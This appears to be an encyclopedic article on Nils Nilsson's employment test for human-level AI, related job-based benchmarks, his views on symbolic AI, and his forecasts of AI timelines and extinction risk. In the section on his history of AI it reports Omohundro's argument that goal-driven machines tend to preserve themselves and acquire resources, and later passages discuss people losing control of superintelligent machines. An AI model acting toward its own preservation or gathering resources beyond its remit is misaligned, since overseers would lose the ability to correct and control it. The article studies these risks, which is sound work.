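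Brynjolfsson's argument is still strong on timing. People would need political power to obtain those dividends, and they may have less of it once nobody needs their labor. A society that wanted to follow Nilsson would have to set up the new sources of income before machines scored very high on the employment test.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, suggested that engineers could give robots minds so different from human ones that people and robots would be relatively good at different things. Comparative advantage would then leave people something to trade, but, as in Simon's version of the argument, it would not guarantee them a living wage.

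### Who took up the test

The clearest case of Nilsson's influence is *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a plan for AGI research that grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. The researchers thought human intelligence was too varied for a detailed measuring system, so they settled for a "pragmatic, high-level goal", for which they quoted Nilsson's 2005 essay.

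IBM's program Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, gave Adams and colleagues a good example of why the machine should be educable. To use its technology in insurance or a call center, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score new data. Adams and colleagues likened this to brain surgery for every new kind of task, so their first requirement was that new tasks should not need reprogramming. They also listed long-term, continual existence among the characteristics of a suitable agent. This resembles the computer individual in Nilsson's address, but they took the list from John Laird and Robert Wray.

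Adams and colleagues, however, arranged their milestones along human development from birth to adulthood instead of measuring progress by the fraction of jobs a machine could do. This fits an educable system better than a job list does, since a program with the abilities of a six-year-old would be a great advance but would score close to zero on the employment test.

Others compared the test with rival proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, included it in a survey of definitions, *What is AGI?* (2013). The survey called it "even more demanding" than Ben Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree. That seems right, because Nilsson's test includes practical work, such as repairing a roof, that few degrees require. Foresight Institute's *AI* called it the "Nilsson Test" and ranked it above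 the Wozniak test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home. The author doubted that any robot of the time could come close to passing even the coffee test.

The test became easier to pass as it became better known. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* described it as requiring a machine to do one economically important job at least as well as people do. A single performance program could pass that version, which defeats the purpose of Nilsson's proposal.

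Several later definitions of advanced AI also refer to work. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The roboticist Rodney Brooks described AGI through two agents "that do real work", one caring for elderly people and one planning logistics. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed judging a machine by whether it could earn that sum. These ideas clearly resemble Nilsson's, but that is not evidence that any of them came from him, because judging machines by useful work is a simple enough idea for people to reach independently.

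Some definitions do not involve jobs. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that existing AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Nilsson could have agreed without calling those systems human-level, because he also required human-level systems to do housekeeping.

### From a list of jobs to benchmarks

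Nilsson never ran his employment test. The closest equivalents are recent benchmarks made from real paid work. Two from 2025 show how much the result depends on the unit of work.

OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task calls for a product such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in about 48 per cent of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

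The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The projects took about 29 hours each on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, a standard close to Nilsson's "acceptably". In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

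Much stronger models have come out since, so neither figure describes the AI of late 2026. The gap between them is still informative because the models date from about the same period. GDPval defined each task in advance and supplied the necessary files. A freelancer has to carry a project through many steps, and errors add up. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the project without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

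An AI can score well on single tasks without replacing the worker. Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes, an AI does it acceptably 70 per cent of the time, and the worker needs 15 minutes to check each result. Redoing the 30 per cent that fail adds an average of 18 minutes per task, for a total of 33 minutes. The AI saves 45 per cent of the worker's time, but the employer still needs somebody who can do the whole task. Whether the firm then employs fewer people depends on how much more work it can sell.

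Both benchmarks also leave out physical work, because a model can only deliver files. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly physical, including dishwasher, farm worker and small engine repairer. A program that could do everything possible at a computer but nothing else would score at most 14 out of 22, or 64 per cent.

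## Late views on symbols, timelines, risk and belief, 2006–2019

A machine gets credit on the employment test for doing a job, whatever method it uses, but Nilsson also had views about method. He had spent much of his career on programs that reason with symbols. By the mid-2000s, many researchers doubted that such programs would ever be intelligent, and he answered them in a paper for a volume marking fifty years of AI. Over the next few years, he also gave dates and probabilities for human-level AI and for the danger it might pose.

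### The physical symbol system hypothesis

A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures made of symbols, such as lists or sentences, and makes new structures from them. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that such a system has what is necessary and sufficient for intelligent action. Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* reproduces their definitions of both terms. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence.

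In *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, Nilsson (2007) sorted attacks on the hypothesis into four groups. Some critics said that computers manipulate meaningless symbols, because nothing connects the symbols to the world. Nilsson replied that Newell and Simon had included this connection in their definition, under which a symbol designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. Shakey's symbols meet this standard, since camera images could correct the sentence about a box's position, and that sentence then guided the robot.

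Other critics said that the brain is not a computer. In his 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed their contrasts: the brain is highly parallel, analog, embodied and tolerant of faults, while a computer is mainly serial, digital, disembodied and prone to crashes. He answered that both have many levels of description. A computer has currents in transistors at a low level, logic gates higher up, and data structures, plans and goals above those. A brain has chemical reactions at one level, neurons at another, and perhaps beliefs and intentions near the top. Neurons are unlike transistors, but the higher levels could still resemble each other.

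A related criticism was that much apparently intelligent behavior is mindless. Ant colonies and even plants cope with complicated surroundings without manipulating symbols, and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack extended the point to people, whose minds depend largely on chemical activity. The comparison of levels answers Pollack well, because computers carry out plans even though the electric currents in them are mindless. It is less convincing against the example of the ants, which suggests that some useful behavior needs no symbols at any level. But Newell and Simon were writing about general intelligence, which ant colonies do not have.

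Nilsson conceded most to the critics who held that intelligence requires non-symbolic processing. He accepted that perception in particular may work on signals rather than symbols. He argued that a digital computer can simulate any such process, but that a symbolic description of the simulation would be too clumsy to explain anything. He therefore expected intelligent machines to combine both kinds of processing, and he recognized that some would see this as weakening the claim that symbol processing is sufficient for intelligence. In the 2008 lecture he called the physical symbol system hypothesis "just a hypothesis" and listed imitation of the brain, including neural networks, among six approaches that might succeed.

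Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems. One of Nilsson's examples in the lecture was a 1987 network that turned written English words into sounds. Training adjusted its numerical weights to make the sounds more correct. Nobody wrote pronunciation rules for it, and no single weight stands for such a rule. Language models work on the same principle at a far larger scale.

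Whether neural networks' success counts against the hypothesis depends on what a symbol is. In his slides, Nilsson explains "physical symbol system" as simply "a computer". In that sense, a neural network running on computer chips is also a physical symbol system, and its success supports the claim of sufficiency, although the claim then means little more than that computers can be intelligent. In a narrower sense, a symbol stands for something such as a box or a room, as in Shakey's list of sentences. Neural networks are then evidence against the claim of necessity, because their builders put no such symbols inside them. They do not refute it, because a trained network may have formed internal structures that function as symbols, and researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

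Neural networks don't disprove sufficiency in the narrow sense either. Hand-built symbolic programs fell behind, but a much larger one might still work. Neural networks most weakened Nilsson's own 1983 claim that sentences like those of formal logic are the core of AI, because they acquired a wide range of abilities without anyone supplying such sentences.

### *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*

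Nilsson's history of AI, which Cambridge University Press published in 2010, runs from Aristotle to the driverless cars of the 2000s. Most of its 35 chapters explain how particular programs and techniques work. Others cover Japanese and American government projects of the 1980s, the philosophical critics, and the "AI winter", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. Nilsson defines intelligence as the quality that enables something "to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". By this definition, intelligence is a matter of degree, and some cameras and many animals are near the bottom of the scale.

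In the last chapter, Nilsson predicted that researchers would achieve human-level AI, "probably" in this century. He expected them to keep trying because machines would be cheaper than employees and because people who want to understand the brain would go on building models of it. Two of his colleagues, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, rejected the goal and said there was no shortage of human minds. Nilsson thought the economic pressure would be irresistible however many people there were.

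Nilsson favored working toward human-level AI in stages. Rodney Brooks had suggested aiming for the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. In 1996, Nilsson had set his own challenge of building a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming, and would learn tasks its builders had not foreseen. STAIR, a Stanford robot, was one project heading in that direction. It could pick up keys, screwdrivers and other kinds of objects that were not in its training data, and it succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time.

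The chapter also covers risks. Nilsson quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He calls some of Ray Kurzweil's related predictions "rather outlandish" and leaves readers to judge the rest. He quotes Jack Schwartz's fear that dictators could rule with robot armies needing few human participants. He also describes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that machines built to pursue goals effectively will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Omohundro therefore wanted developers to build in human values from the start.

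Nilsson called these concerns valid. He added that people would first have to agree on what human values are, which would be "tough" when disagreements about values often lead to wars. He also thought society was already in a precarious position, because fewer and fewer people understood the technologies that everyone had to trust. Even so, he ended with the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that a small part of the wealth that machines create could let people live comfortably. He did not estimate how likely the worst outcomes were.

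### Kruel's questionnaire

He gave such an estimate soon afterwards, in reply to Alexander Kruel. Kruel emailed AI experts questions about risk and published their answers between 2011 and 2013, according to LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. Nilsson mentions an article from October 2011 in his reply, so he probably wrote it in late 2011 or 2012. He warned that his answers might be hasty.

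Kruel asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Nilsson objected that intelligence has many components, and that machines were already ahead in some of them, such as chess and calculus. He replaced the question with one based on his employment test: when will AI be able to do around 80 per cent of human jobs as well as people or better? He gave these estimates:

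- **Machines can do about 80 per cent of jobs:** 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100.
- **Human-level AI improves itself to a superhuman level:** 5 per cent within hours, 50 per cent within days and 90 per cent within five years.
- **Badly done AI causes human extinction:** 0.01 per cent during this century. "Beyond that, who knows?"

Nilsson thought people were less aware of the risks of AI than they should be. He wanted safety research to proceed alongside work on AI itself, with slightly more funding immediately, then much more, and vastly more as general AI came closer. For this century, he was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons, global warming and other environmental damage than about AI. He also thought Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Ng and others who were modeling how the brain's cortex learns were "on the right track", a further step toward non-symbolic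 methods.

Nilsson's low estimate of the risk of human extinction was not unusual. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that most of the 37 experts Kruel interviewed seem to have found extinction implausible. Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea ludicrous, while Peter Gacs put it near 1 per cent, a hundred times Nilsson's figure. Michael Dyer was certain that people would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

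### Do the probabilities fit together?

The figures are consistent, although some readers thought it odd to expect superhuman machines within decades and see almost no danger in them. If human-level AI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and then a 90 per cent chance of becoming superhuman within five years, the chance of superhuman AI by about the end of the century is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. If the overall chance that AI causes extinction is 0.01 per cent, and only superhuman AI could cause it, the chance of extinction given superhuman AI is 0.01 / 0.81, or about 0.012 per cent (one in 8,100).

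The possibility that superhuman AI might come too late in the century to do harm doesn't help much either. Nilsson's figures give a 45 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.9) that it exists by about 2055. Even if all the risk lay in those cases, the risk if superhuman AI existed by then would be only 0.022 per cent.

Kruel asked for the probability of extinction given badly done AI, by which he meant a general AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. If Nilsson answered the question as Kruel put it, his estimate of 0.01 per cent assumes that developers have already built such a machine. That is a bolder claim than an unconditional estimate of 0.01 per cent, and the success of safety research cannot explain it.

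The estimates are easier to reconcile given how Nilsson measured "superhuman". Kruel asked about "massive superhuman intelligence", but Nilsson said he was using the employment test. A machine could count as superhuman on that test by doing most jobs somewhat better than people do, even if it couldn't outwit all of humanity. Still, the jobs on such a list include programmer and security guard, and machines that did nearly all of them would control much of what people depend on.

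By the same standard, his estimate of a 50 per cent chance within days looks too high. Many jobs, such as roofing, are physical, and a program cannot do them just by rewriting itself. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina, who answered the same questionnaire, pointed out that rapid self-improvement would require robots to build or modify hardware. Nilsson's figure makes sense only if suitable robots already exist and just need better software.

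To accept a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction, Nilsson would have had to believe that people would almost certainly keep control of superhuman machines, that machines beyond human control would almost never kill everyone, or some combination of the two. If the chance of losing control were 1 per cent, only about one loss of control in 80 could end in extinction. If it were 50 per cent, only about one in 4,000 could. According to the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, and people could lose control without dying out, but Nilsson's figure leaves very little room for either to go wrong.

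He gave no argument for either belief in his answers to Kruel, and his remark in his history about how hard it is to agree on human values suggests the opposite. He could have reasoned that no technology had yet come close to ending humanity, but no earlier technology could do most of what people do.

His advice on safety research is easier to defend, and it does not depend on a high estimate of the risk. With about seven billion people alive at the time, a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 700,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. That justifies a good deal of spending if the research can reduce the risk.

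### Nilsson's dates beside later forecasts

In 1983 Nilsson had expected machines to be capable of nearly all work by about 2033. Drawing a straight line between his later probabilities for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 16 per cent chance by 2033, and that is for the easier standard of machines able to do 80 per cent of jobs. He had become much less confident about the date, but no less confident that machines would eventually get there.

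The largest survey for comparison is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covered 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecast for occupations was about 70 years later than the one for tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

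Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The median forecast for "full automation" from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecast | What machines can do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
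|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, about 2012 | About 80% of jobs, as well as people or better | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Median of 20 of Kruel's experts (AI Impacts) | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming, roughly as well as people | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2037 | 2116 | – |
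| Legg (The Decoder) | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | – | 2028 | – |
| Erdil (Patel) | "Full automation", with no definition in the summary | – | 2040 | – |

Nilsson's dates were later than those of Kruel's other experts, but he was forecasting something broader, because the jobs he considered included manual work. Legg's minimal AGI does not require manual work either, so it could arrive in 2028 without meeting Nilsson's standard. A program confined to a computer could do at most 64 per cent of the jobs in Nilsson's sample, and robots would have to do some of the rest. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

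The 2023 survey also gives reason to treat all such dates with caution, because its results depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, as Nilsson did for Kruel, while the others received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first method put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. If Nilsson's answer depended as much on the method, Kruel could have obtained a considerably later date by giving him the years and asking for the probabilities.

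Recent forecasts seem to have erred in the other direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected slower progress than occurred. Nilsson's estimate of 50 per cent by 2050 therefore looks cautious, at least for work at a computer.

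Experts also still disagree about how fast AI could improve itself. Erdil doubts that AI will soon speed up AI research enormously on a fixed stock of chips, and he gives about a 20 per cent chance that this leads to AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Nilsson assumed that human-level AI already existed when he gave his figure of 50 per cent within days, so it is not directly comparable with theirs, but it implies very fast change after that point.

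Researchers' views have moved furthest from Nilsson's on the risk of extinction. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of those surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Ten per cent is a thousand times Nilsson's estimate.

### Beliefs as revisable models

Nilsson had also told Kruel that he was drafting a book on how to evaluate beliefs. The finished book, *Understanding Beliefs* (Nilsson, 2014), treats beliefs as models of the world that people construct and hold with different degrees of confidence. It places quantum mechanics and astrology in the same category, since people invented both to explain what they observed, but the evidence makes quantum mechanics far more credible. Nilsson counts knowledge as belief too, and Taylor's review of the book notes that its glossary defines "know" as a word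 for a belief that someone holds very strongly.

Nilsson recommended testing beliefs by borrowing methods from science and consulting experts. He warned about "belief traps", in which people hold on to beliefs that would not survive critical examination. He thought the best way out was to expose one's beliefs to other people's reasoned criticism.

By these standards, his forecasts are statements of confidence that he should have been ready to change. The usual rule for changing a belief is to multiply its odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. He gave a 50 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that machines would be able to do 80 per cent of jobs by 2050. If the progress since 2012 is three times as likely if they will reach that level by then as if they will not, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The factor of three is invented,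 but the example shows how far ordinary evidence can move such a forecast.

Nilsson's 0.01 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction would rise to only about 1 per cent even after evidence that is a hundred times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. Anyone who starts that low therefore needs very good reasons. Nilsson gave Kruel the number without reasons, so critics had little to examine.
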